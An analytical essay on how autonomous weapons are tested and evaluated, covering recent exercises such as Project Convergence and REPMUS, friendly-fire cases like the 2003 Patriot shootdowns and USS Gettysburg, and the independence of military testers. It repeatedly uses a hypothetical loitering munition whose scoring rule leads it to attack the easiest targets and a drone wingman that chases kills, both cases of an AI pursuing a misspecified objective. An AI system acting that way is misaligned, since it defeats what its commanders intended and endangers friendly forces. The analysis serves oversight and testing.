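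In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had controlled Anduril's jet, now called the FQ-44, from the fighter's cockpit. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) says the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone "high-level directives". Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that the combat was simulated.

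In a dogfight test, developers set the objective before take-off, but with a drone wingman, the pilot supplies part of it during the flight and the software has to fill in the rest. If the pilot orders the drone to protect the formation, the drone might chase a distant enemy and leave the formation exposed, because its training rewarded destroying enemies.

On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew coordinated air combat manoeuvres over the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). Stassis (2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew them in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The announcement established that the software could do these things, but not how well it chose what to do.

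In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA will use F-16s with this kit to test several agents together at long range under a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war, according to DARPA (2026).

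The dogfights were easy to score because the other aircraft could be assumed to be an enemy. Beyond visual range, the agent cannot assume this, and a pilot watching from the cockpit cannot see the target either. In AlphaDogfight, anyone who knew the training rules could spot a forbidden attack on the screen. At long range, a missile fired at the wrong aircraft may look exactly like a correct shot until somebody checks what the target was.

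## What do published exercises measure?

Militaries use exercises to practise operations and experiments to find out what a new machine or idea can do. Unlike a test, neither has a pass mark fixed in advance, so the loitering munition could fly in both for years without anyone having to decide whether it had passed.

Neither counts as fielding under Directive 3000.09, so a weapon can take part in both before its second senior review. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, a phase that Breaking Defense (2023) says includes field experiments. Experimenters need some of this freedom because they often can't say beforehand what a prototype will be good for. But the public learns about many autonomous systems mainly through these events, and sees only the results that organisers release or reporters uncover.

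### Whether the data got through

Project Convergence is the US Army's leading series of experiments with new technology. In July 2026, its latest large event, Capstone 6, brought more than 9,700 people to Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. An Army division fought the base's resident mock enemy force while trying out Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system of software and communications meant to give units shared data.

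The network influenced which machines took part. In Borgeson's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026), an Army official says the first question about a new sensor is now "does it talk to NGC2?" A preparatory experiment in March measured whether data from an aviation unit reached an artillery unit. NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command, control goal* reports that Capstone 5, a year earlier, had extended a shared digital map of the battlefield to battalions.

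Soldiers at Capstone 6 used drones to find enemy vehicles and simulate attacks on them. One unit had software that let one operator fly three drones. The soldiers identified targets on a video feed and decided which were worth attacking, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). For Anduril's Bolt-M drone, the military required a person to take part in every decision that involved AI. Some drones would fly home by themselves if they lost their connection.

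In the desert, drones overheated, lost their signal behind ridges and sent back poor video when the enemy jammed them, and soldiers had to end some flights early. No soldier DefenseScoop interviewed said the drones were on the new network, although Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected. The Army had kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the event more realistic, but made it harder for the manufacturers to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake.

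Sergeant Ramontez Bennett told DefenseScoop that he had to consider whether a target was worth a Bolt-M, because if he used it on enemy soldiers, he might later meet an armoured vehicle and have nothing to stop it. The munition's choice is similar, but the easy-target design from the earlier trials never saves its warhead for the important radar.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command focused on NGC2, combining soldiers' comments with network data and system logs. Evaluators could find the munition's fault in such logs if the logs recorded which radars it detected and which it attacked. They could not find it from connectivity figures alone, because the easy-target design would have a perfect record for passing data if it reported its target's position to the right headquarters on all 60 flights. The command also collected feedback on the drones, but had no results on NGC2 to share when DefenseScoop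 published its article in August.

### Whether the machines kept working

Australia, Britain and the United States share military technology under a partnership called AUKUS. In late 2023 they ran a trial called TORVICE in South Australia, in which unarmed British and American ground vehicles represented mobile launchers. Their missions included simulated long-range strikes and route reconnaissance, and Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with jamming, lasers and satellite navigation interference.

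The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) says the trial tested whether vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* says the purpose was to find and fix vulnerabilities. Neither says how many missions the vehicles completed or who could stop them.

A completion rate would need a careful definition. If false navigation signals put a launcher 2 km from its firing point, the vehicle's own log could still show that it had arrived, so somebody outside the vehicle has to check where it went.

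The partners next took AI-equipped drones to Project Convergence in 2024, where a human operator used them to locate and attack targets on the ground. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that the AI shortened the time needed to identify targets, but it does not give the size of the reduction or the share of identifications that were correct. A system can become faster by doing fewer checks, so the shorter time is hard to interpret without the error rate.

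In a three-week experiment on Salisbury Plain in England, reported in June 2026, soldiers sent up to six drones at a time to search an area. Software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent pictures back to an operator. The drones had trouble recognising targets in woodland, so engineers retrained the AI models in the field while people confirmed what the drones had found. The experiment ended with "assessed missions", but the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) gives no scores for them and describes no procedure for stopping the swarm.

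Retraining in the field is a sensible way to improve a recogniser quickly. But if the engineers retrained the models on the same woods where they assessed them, the models may have learned features of those woods rather than of woodland in general. Testing on withheld data would guard against this, but people running an experiment are not obliged to do so.

### Who won

REPMUS, an annual exercise run by the Portuguese Navy with NATO, came closer to scoring the result of an attack. *Ukraine shares lessons learned at NATO unmanned exercises*, by Rozouvan, Dee and White, reports that Ukraine led a "red" force against a "blue" force of NATO units off Portugal in September 2025, and that umpires judged the outcome. The red force listed 61 drones, 57 of them boats, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Ukraine's Navy Leads Opposing Force at REPMUS 2025 in Portugal*.

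The German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* later reported that the red force won all five scenarios. According to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine wins all 5 scenarios at NATO REPMUS 2025 Naval exercises*, which relays the report, a drone won as soon as it had locked onto its target at close range. In one scenario the drones made enough simulated hits to sink a frigate, and five minutes later the blue crew were still asking in a group chat whether the attack had begun. Ukrainska Pravda's *How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises* (2026) gives a looser version of the rule, in which the side targeting enemy ships counted as the winner.

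Either rule is a reasonable test of whether ships can detect fast drone boats, and the blue crew's question is a useful result. But either would be a poor rule for judging an autonomous weapon. If the loitering munition won whenever it began a dive at a radar, the easy-target design would win all 60 of the earlier trials. The battery-first design would win only 10, because in the other 50 the enemy crew switched off their radar and left it nothing to dive at. Yet 54 more aircraft came through safely with the battery-first design.

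The people running REPMUS did not judge the exercise by who won. According to Rozouvan and colleagues, Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida, who led the blue force, said that "the question is not who is winning" and that he cared more about developing tactics. He also wanted the exercise recorded so that others could reproduce what the forces did. With good recordings, analysts could later score the exercise differently, for example by counting the boats that attacked an escort when they should have attacked the convoy.

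Defense-Aerospace reports that range staff jammed both sides every afternoon from five to six. This gave each part of the exercise a comparable amount of interference. A fixed hour makes comparison easier, but it also lets crews prepare. A real enemy would jam at the worst moment, such as the last seconds of an attack.

In the more elaborate 2026 exercise, a Portuguese frigate with up to 30 drone escorts patrolled a closed area of sea, and more than 60 aerial and surface drones attacked it. The attacking aerial drones found the frigate and guided the surface drones towards it. Nine command systems exchanged data through a common NATO standard and shared a picture that included civilian ships and aircraft. *REPMUS 26* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that officials did not discuss the outcome at the time.

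That shared picture could help a weapon avoid a merchant ship, so it would be useful to know whether any attackers went for the wrong vessel. But people had already told the red force which ship to attack, so the scenario, like the one-on-one dogfights, left out most of the problem of choosing a target. Reuters also reports that Ukraine's naval drones are mainly remote-controlled, so a Ukrainian win may reflect an operator's skill more than the quality of any software. The published accounts do not identify who could call off a drone that was going wrong.

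Organisers were more willing to publish the number of machines. The European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025) reports about 300 uncrewed platforms at REPMUS, while Navy Leaders' *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability* (2025) reports 276. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Allies Advance Maritime Innovation through Dynamic Messenger 2025* (2025), on the NATO exercise held alongside REPMUS, gives a figure of more than 260. NATO also used new software to collect and analyse data for its lessons learned, but the summary does not include the findings. The Portuguese Navy withheld details of individual platforms for security reasons.

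### How many arrived on time

Replicator was a Pentagon purchasing effort, not an exercise, but it shows how a count can replace a mission as the public goal. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said that only hundreds had been fielded by the deadline.

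Anyone can check a promise to field a certain number of weapons, which is an advantage over a promise of "improved capability". But a thousand munitions for easy targets would count the same as a thousand that protected strike aircraft. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems have the range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather, and notes that some members of Congress had struggled to get information about the effort.

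The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first group of systems could meet the Pacific command's operational needs. That bears much more directly on the question of a wrong objective than a count of deliveries does. The findings are secret, and the notice for the evaluation states that no redacted version is available.

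The Pentagon has since dissolved Replicator in favor of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### The collision off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a trial off California to show off its best autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Footage shows the second boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

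A few weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

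This points to malfunction rather than a wrong objective. But the boat that hit the stalled one may have failed to detect it, lost a command to stop, or followed a route whose planners assumed that every other boat would keep moving. The last of these would be a fault in its instructions. The public record does not show which it was, or who had the means to stop the boat.

The Navy declined to comment, and the collision became public only because Reuters obtained the videos. But in April, the Navy office that buys drone boats had announced on LinkedIn that the software controlling one of the two models had been successfully demonstrated.

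### What reached the public

Most of the published results are of one kind. "None given" in an entry below means that the public accounts report no measurement, though one may have been taken.

| Event | Speed, numbers or connectivity | Wrong engagements, rule violations or aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence Capstone 6, 2026 | Passing data over the network; nearly 100 technologies | Soldiers ended some flights because of heat or lost links; no count given |
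| AUKUS swarm trial, 2026 | Up to six drones at once, compared with two before | None given |
| AUKUS drones at Project Convergence, 2024 | Faster identification of targets; data shared among three countries | None given |
| TORVICE, 2023 | Many missions; connectivity under attack | None given |
| REPMUS, 2025 | Some 260 to 300 systems; five red wins out of five | None given |
| REPMUS, 2026 | More than 60 attackers; nine linked command systems | None given |
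| Replicator, 2023–25 | Thousands promised, hundreds fielded | None given |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | A successful software demonstration | No wrong engagements or aborts given; Reuters revealed a collision and a capsizing |

Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. An unarmed search drone cannot attack the wrong target, though it can report one. Figures for wrong identifications would also help an enemy design decoys. But security does not require withholding all information about conduct. DARPA kept the X-62A's dogfight results secret but still said that the aircraft had flown safely.

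### Combat as a test in Ukraine

Weapons in Ukraine face an enemy intent on defeating them, which no exercise can fully reproduce. According to Cazalet, Ukrainian forces receive new technology through REPMUS and then try it in exercises and in battle. Captain Caldeira de Carvalho, who directs the Portuguese Navy's experimentation centre, describes this as an exchange in which NATO countries supply equipment and training, and the Ukrainians contribute combat experience to doctrine and tactics.

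Part of that exchange shows up in the exercises. Defense News' *Ukraine navy, a battle-tested force, plays enemy in NATO drone drill* (2025) reported that the red force's 2025 scenarios drew on what Ukrainians were seeing at the front. American soldiers at Capstone 6 hung sunshades over their armoured vehicles to foil drones, as both armies in the war had done early on. These changes to tactics and training are well documented, but the accounts contain much less about design. None of them traces a particular change in a weapon's software to a failed attack in Ukraine, though manufacturers may well make such changes without announcing them.

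Combat records can also mislead the engineers who receive them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit launches 100 munitions that send back video by radio. Seventy keep their radio link, and 63 of those hit the target the crew wanted. The enemy jams the other 30, and 15 of those hit the right target. The unit has video only from the first 70, so its records show a success rate of 90 per cent when the true rate is 78 per cent. The records also omit any case in which a jammed munition hit something else.

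A wrong objective would be even harder to spot, because a video of a burning surveillance radar looks like a success. The commander would notice if the strike aircraft were shot down, but might blame the pilots, the weather or a better enemy crew. No one in a war would send aircraft past a missile battery without the munition just to provide a comparison.

Success in one war may not carry over to another mission either. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian troops hold fixed positions and know roughly where the enemy is, whereas American forces expect to move. A munition that worked well against radars in known locations might need a different objective when it has to search for them.

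### Do experiments find faults or hide them?

Organisers argue that experiments exist to find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Colonel Shaun Conlin, who helped run Capstone 6, told Borgeson that the Army allowed more "free play" because strictly controlled experiments had not always shown whether a new system could withstand combat. The Bolt-M's trouble with the heat at Fort Irwin supports the organisers' argument. Anduril said it was already changing the system's cooling, software and operating procedures in response.

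Experiments can also end in rejection. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who launched Replicator, wrote *Move Fast and Scale* with her former speechwriter, Sherman. *Move Fast and Scale* reports that of the first 23 projects an earlier Pentagon fund tried in the field, nine were technically mature enough to move on to further development and production. The boat trials led the Pentagon to indefinitely pause a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

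Critics argue that demonstrations favor whatever looks good to visitors. DefenseScoop reported that a drone at Capstone 6 flew for two minutes and landed to scattered applause, and described such displays as customary and meant for the public. Senior Army leaders declared the event a success on the day it ended. *Redefining logistics* (Jones, 2025) presented an autonomous ship-to-shore supply delivery at the previous Capstone as a "breakthrough", and a software company, Scientific Systems (2025), announced that it had "successfully demonstrated" a faster way to find and attack targets at the same event. If leaders and companies would have announced a success almost regardless of what happened, their announcements are very weak evidence that the systems work.

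The organisers' argument is much stronger for malfunctions than for wrong objectives. Soldiers can hardly overlook a drone that overheats, and its manufacturer wants to fix it. But a munition that wrongly attacks the easiest target still shows visitors what they came to see. Requiring technical maturity would not screen out such a munition either, because it can hit the wrong radar very reliably.

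Free play could expose the fault if the strike aircraft, the missile battery and the munition took part in the same event and somebody compared the losses with those from raids without the munition. Organisers would only have to write down beforehand what result would count against the munition and then publish whether it occurred; they would not need a pass mark.

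## Which past accidents came from a wrong specification?

Militaries can keep exercise results private, but they usually investigate friendly fire and publish at least a summary of the findings. These summaries are some of the best public evidence of how automated weapons go wrong. The five accidents below cover the main causes: malfunction, misperception, use outside the intended conditions and wrong specification.

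Two accidents that came from a wrong specification happened within two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both involved Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon.

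Patriot's job in the invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. These missiles home in on a radar's emissions, much as the loitering munition does.

### A Tornado on its way home

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed both airmen in the Tornado.

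The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many models available worldwide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). A jet descending towards an airfield could meet those criteria. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

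The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The crew also had no codes for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

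If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because the crew could have called the neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds.

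### A broken transponder or a bad rule?

US Central Command blamed the accident on the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder's failure contributed, and found that it had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. But the board listed seven other contributory factors, including the criteria for identifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the training and a return route that did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

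The Tornado would not have been shot down if its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had replied correctly, so strictly speaking, a malfunction caused the accident.

However, specifications also have to allow for foreseeable faults. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, and that many training exercises had already shown this. A rule that counts silence as a sign of hostility is unsafe when friendly aircraft often fail to answer. The computer applied its criteria correctly and the crew obeyed their rules of engagement, so a tester who checked them against their written instructions would have passed both.

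The criteria were broad because a narrow rule based on Iraq's known missiles might have missed one that Iraq had bought in secret, and a battery that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and its crew. But someone had to weigh that risk against the danger to friendly jets in this particular war, and criteria written for the whole world could not reflect that judgment. The munition would have a similar fault if its target library contained every air-defence radar on the market, since friendly and neutral countries buy some of the same models.

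### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented firing even though the system stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

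In the official summary, military investigators instead found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary did not explain the misidentification. Both accounts begin with misperception, because the system reported a missile that wasn't there.

According to Hawley, that false report led to a launch because of how the controls were designed. The officer understood the word "ready" differently from how the controls used it for a launcher in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

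The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as having the same effect as standby without the drawback. During the war, the Air Force had taken the blunter step of withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles after that, so it hit no more friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so it was fortunate that Iraq fired no more at the areas Patriot was defending.

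### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did very well by the usual measure of a missile defence. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or some 4,556 for each missile.

When real threats are this rare, even a small error rate produces more false targets than real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose that Patriot recognises all nine missiles and wrongly classifies a fraction *e* of friendly flights. Then

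share of reported targets that are real = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *e*)

| Friendly flights classified as missiles | False targets | Real missiles | Share of targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Even if a classifier were right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, more than four in five of the objects it labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the system would therefore trust missile warnings that were usually wrong.

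The last row matches what happened. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so it spared 99.995 per cent of them. Yet those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The row counts only aircraft shot down, and more flights were probably misclassified, since crews may have recognised some errors in time. Not every flight passed near a Patriot battery, and some passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one million observations, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false targets, more than the number of real missiles.

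The anti-radiation rule had the worst record. Only one of the 11 engagements was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and it killed the Tornado's crew. The nine real targets were all ballistic missiles.

With the same error rate, Patriot would be much safer in a war with many more enemy missiles. Suppose an enemy fired 900 ballistic missiles during those 41,000 flights and Patriot misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000. It would report 41 false targets and 900 real ones, so 96 per cent would be real. Waiting for a person to check each one might then cause more deaths than it prevented. This is why the Defense Science Board described Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq.

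An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be at that altitude, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of error. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its practice after using the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

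### What earlier tests had found

Hawley reviewed two decades of assessments and found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's automatic logic misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct these errors in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about them.

Everyone involved assumed that the crews would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could. The Army classed soldiers' performance as "supportability", separate from the system's performance, and test teams often blamed crews' mistakes on training, which could be improved later. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, described the crews' job as nearly 24 hours of "boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at supervising a machine under those conditions, so the assumption was weak.

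Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992 and his field is human performance. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software.

The error rate would have been hard to measure in small trials, even with attentive crews. If the rate were one in 1,000, a trial with 200 friendly passes would produce no errors about four times in five. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 4,556, testers would need about 13,650 friendly passes without an error, which is practical only in simulation.

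The simulation would also need to include friendly aircraft with silent transponders and flight paths that resemble a missile's, because errors like the Tornado shootdown depend on both conditions. Testers could simulate 13,650 jets with working transponders and learn almost nothing about the danger.

Finding an error does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "all-too-frequent during the test itself". The request to release the software barely addressed the problems with crews and training.

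### A tow plane and a runaway gun

In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was practising in the Pacific with its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. A US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing the target. The gun locked onto the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range.

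The exercise required the aircraft to be clear before the Phalanx gun was free to fire, and the officer did not wait for that. The accident therefore belongs with uses outside the intended conditions, although Phalanx also had no rule that distinguished a tow plane from the target behind it. A more cautious designer might still ask whether the safe use of such a fast gun should depend on one person's timing.

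The other accident happened in October 2007 at a South African army training ground near Lohatlha. A computer-assisted, twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector, killed nine soldiers and wounded more than a dozen others. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, but the official explanation was a mechanical failure.

The dispute matters to engineers who repair such guns, and to anyone who cites the accident as a case of a robot choosing to attack people. It matters much less for judging the gun's objective, because nobody intended the gun to fire along its own line of soldiers, whether a part or a program was responsible.

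### The *Gettysburg* in 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected, and a second narrowly missed another jet. The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing. The captain decided to shoot, so the ship's weapons did not select these targets autonomously. The case is still useful because the captain relied on an automated picture of the sky, as Patriot's crews did.

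Much of the ship's information about nearby aircraft was unreliable. Its IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been dropping out, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) adds that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown".

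People could still have prevented the launch. Navy investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

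This accident combined malfunction and misperception. In its published findings, the Navy does not blame the criteria that defined a hostile missile, although it redacted many of its conclusions. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. Since IFF is meant to identify friendly aircraft, a long enough trial with the carrier's own jets should have exposed the fault without anyone rewriting a requirement. One official in the carrier group complained that the group's joint practice at sea had lasted only two days.

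The sailors, like the operators in 2003, trusted a system that could not reliably recognise friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board had asked almost 20 years earlier why IFF had never received a lasting fix.

### Which cases needed a better requirement?

| Accident | Main cause | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong specification, triggered by a broken transponder | Someone questioning the missile criteria |
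| F/A-18, 2003 | Misperception, then an order that triggered automatic fire | Probably a better test of the existing requirement, with interference and a full chain of command |
| Phalanx, 1996 | Use outside the intended conditions | Keeping to the range's safety procedure |
| South African gun, 2007 | Malfunction, with the faulty part in dispute | Probably a better test or inspection of the existing gun |
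| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Malfunction and misperception | A better test of the existing IFF and data links |

By this count, better tests of existing requirements would probably have caught the problem in three of the five accidents. In a fourth, someone needed to question the requirement itself. In the fifth, the Phalanx case, neither was necessary, and the officer only had to wait.

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the hardest accident to classify. A realistic trial could have exposed the false tracks, but the Army prevented a repeat of the launch itself by adding Weapon Safe, which amounts to a new requirement. A stricter reader could therefore count this accident as a wrong specification, which would put two accidents in each group.

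Trials could also have helped the Tornado's crew. If testers had flown a friendly jet with a failed transponder towards a battery, they would have seen the computer classify it as a missile. But because the jet met every criterion for a missile, someone would still have had to decide that the criteria were wrong.

Five accidents are too few to estimate how common wrong specifications are, and the sample is biased towards faults that investigators notice. Each of these weapons hit something on its own side, so someone had to explain why. If the easy-target munition destroyed a surveillance radar and the missile battery then shot down a strike aircraft, the wreck would contain fragments of an enemy missile, and an inquiry might never look at the munition.

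## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

Years before 2003, Army tests showed that Patriot's automatic logic misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully corrected the errors. Finding a fault helps only if the tester can report it to somebody who will act on it, and that depends partly on whom the tester works for.

### From the contractor to Congress

According to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), contractors usually test a weapon first, and developmental and operational testing follow. Contractors and government staff share the developmental testing. Some programme offices have their own test officials, who run trials or review the contractor's data. GAO reports that only the government conducts operational tests, for which the services have their own agencies.

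Most of these testers work for an organisation that helped to define the loitering munition's objective:

| Tester | Answers to | What that organisation has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineers | The company selling the munition | The scoring rule |
| Programme office's test staff | The programme manager | The contract and the schedule |
| Service test agency | The head of the service | The requirement |
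| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The defense secretary and Congress | Nothing, unless the office advised on the requirement |

The engineer who wrote the rule "one point per emitter silenced" presumably believed that the commander wanted emitters silenced. If the same engineer tests the munition, he or she will probably count silenced emitters, and the munition will pass. This can happen even when the engineer is careful and honest. Someone who had no part in writing the rule is more likely to ask why the commander wanted the radars silenced.

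An outside tester who receives only the written requirement can do little more than check the munition against it. To find a fault in the requirement itself, a tester needs the freedom to question it and enough knowledge of air strikes to know what to ask.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors all operational testing in the department and may take concerns straight to the defense secretary without anyone's approval, under the statute published by govinfo. The Director and staff are also independent of the Pentagon's acquisition chief, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

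The Director has the most power over the largest programmes. According to GAO, the office must approve their operational test plans. *10 U.S.C. § 4171*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also bars these programmes from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. A programme for a cheap munition would probably be too small for either rule to apply.

Experts disagree about how early independent testers should get involved. Defense One (2025) reported that Amy Henninger, then the nominee for Director, told senators that operational testing should be "integral from the beginning" and help shape requirements. A tester who joined that early could have added the strike aircraft to the munition's requirement before anyone built it. But that tester might later have to judge the munition against a requirement they helped write. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon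 Wars 2.0?* argues that blurring the line between developmental and operational testing compromises the integrity of tests. A test agency could assign different people to advise on the requirement and to judge the final trial, but it would need more staff.

### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

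Unnamed sources gave Defense News another motive for the decision, which they said was at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a national missile defence project (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). Hegseth's order does not mention Golden Dome.

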